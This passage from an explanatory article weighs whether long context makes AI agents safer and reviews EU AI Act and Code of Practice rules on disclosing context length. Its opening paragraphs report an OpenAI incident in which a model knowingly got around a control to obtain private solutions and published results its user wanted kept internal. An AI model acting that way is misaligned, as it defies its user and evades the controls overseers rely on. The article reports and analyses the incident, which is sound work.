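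Better memory can't solve every problem OpenAI described. When the model tried to obtain the private solutions, its reasoning showed that it was knowingly getting around a control, so better recall alone would not have stopped it. It is less clear whether better recall would have stopped the model from publishing the results. The user had asked it to keep them inside the company, but the contest's instructions were to post them publicly. OpenAI doesn't say whether the model lost track of the user's request or gave the contest's instructions priority.

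The same skill could also make an agent more dangerous, because a model that remembers its user's instructions over a week of work can probably remember an unauthorised plan for as long. OpenAI's finding is a reason not to treat long-context ability as purely a risk, but it isn't evidence that more of it always makes an agent safer.

### Context length in law and policy

No law, safety framework or developer policy appears to set a maximum context length to make agents safer. Microsoft's cap limited the number of turns in one product, and none of the safeguards OpenAI lists limits context length.

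The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose context length but allows a window of any size. Under the European Commission's *Annex XII*, which reproduces that part of the Act, a provider must tell companies that build on its model the maximum size of inputs and outputs, such as the context window length.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how providers can meet these duties. Providers use the documentation form in its transparency chapter to report the maximum input and output size for text, images, audio and video, or write "N/A" if they haven't defined one. They give the maximum input size to companies that build on the model and, on request, to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, but not to national authorities. The code encourages providers to consider publishing the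 information but doesn't require it.

The form would give a regulator trying to restrain agents only one of the numbers it needed, the maximum input size, which is close to the served window. The regulator couldn't tell from that number how long the training sequences were, how well the model uses a long input, or what a harness can carry from one window to the next. The form also has a field for a general description of the main training stages, where a provider might mention long-context training, but none for sequence length.

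Another gap is that the documentation duties don't apply to free and open-source models that meet the Act's conditions, unless they fall into the Act's "systemic risk" category, which covers the most capable models. If someone extends a model's context window and legally counts as the provider of the modified version, their commitments under the code cover only the modification. Such rules are also hard to enforce against people who run downloaded weights privately.

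For models with systemic risk, the code lists possible sources of that risk, including the ability to operate autonomously, long-horizon planning, access to tools and a lack of human oversight. Context length isn't on the list. The list is open-ended, so a provider could count a very long context window as a source of risk, but the code doesn't require it to. Providers must also test these models under conditions that match their expected use, including similar harnesses and tools, and budget for sufficiently long test runs. These testing requirements are close to what OpenAI concluded from its own incidents.
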